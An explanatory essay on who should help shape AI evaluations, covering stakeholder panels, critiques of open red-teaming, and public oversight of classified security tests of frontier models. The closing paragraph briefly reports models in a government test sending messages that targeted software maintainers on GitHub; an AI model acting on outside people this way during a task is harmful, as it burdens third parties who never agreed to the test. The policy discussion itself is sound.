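A deployer's interests can differ from those of the people it serves. A hospital may consider a chatbot successful if it shortens the phone queue, while a patient may care more about reaching a nurse. Branford and Kraft, two philosophers and AI researchers in Germany, argue that the people affected should have a say in how AI is evaluated. In *The Benchmark Trap*, published in August 2026, they call on regulators to provide places where "diverse stakeholders can meaningfully deliberate and contest decisions".

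Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described several forms of oppression. One is powerlessness, which here means living with decisions based on scores that you can't check, challenge or reinterpret. They count professional deployers among the powerless, because deployers too usually have to take a model's scores at face value. A hospital can therefore lack power over a model's developer while having a lot of power over its own patients.

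A review of 445 benchmarks for language models found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none. Patients could help with definitions, because whether a chatbot's answer is "helpful" depends partly on whether the reader can act on it, and an engineer may not know that.

Inviting the public isn't enough by itself. Branford and Kraft support the criticism that open red-teaming and websites where people vote for the better of two answers often amount to free labour for AI companies. Participants choose from options set by others and have little room to disagree with the question. The hospital could do better by paying a panel of patients to help decide which mistakes matter most, showing them the results and replying in writing if it rejects their advice.

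The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether such panels improve evaluations. It describes AI research as a closed cycle in which those who build the systems decide how to judge them, but this fits government testing less well because several testing bodies write some of their own tests. The case for including patients is strongest where the disagreement is about values. A panel has a claim to help decide how many unnecessary trips to the emergency department are worth one heart attack caught in time, but it has no special insight into whether a grader misread an answer.

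### Public involvement in classified tests

Security tests are the hardest case, because a public meeting can't discuss an unpatched weakness in hospital software. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that even developers have little chance to challenge a model's designation as a "covered frontier model". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

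Much of what people would want to debate isn't secret, though. A panel wouldn't need to see any test tasks to discuss whether officials should count an uncertain score for or against the developer, which services most need protection, and how soon to publish a summary. The NSA could still decide how to measure hacking ability.

A few people from outside the agencies could get security clearance to see the tasks themselves and act for the public. They might include a hospital's security chief and somebody from a patients' or civil-liberties group. They would need the right to record objections, and the agency would have to publish how many it received and how many it accepted. They could represent the public only in a limited way, because they couldn't tell the people they represent what they had seen, and the agency granting clearance might screen out its critics. Nolan reports that Representative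 Lori Trahan wants to go further and put oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

The software maintainers whom the models targeted in the GitHub incidents had no part in the government's test, and a seat on a panel would have done little to help them that week. They needed prompt notice that the messages came from an AI test, and a contact who could stop the test and help with any damage. A testing body can provide both without revealing a classified task.
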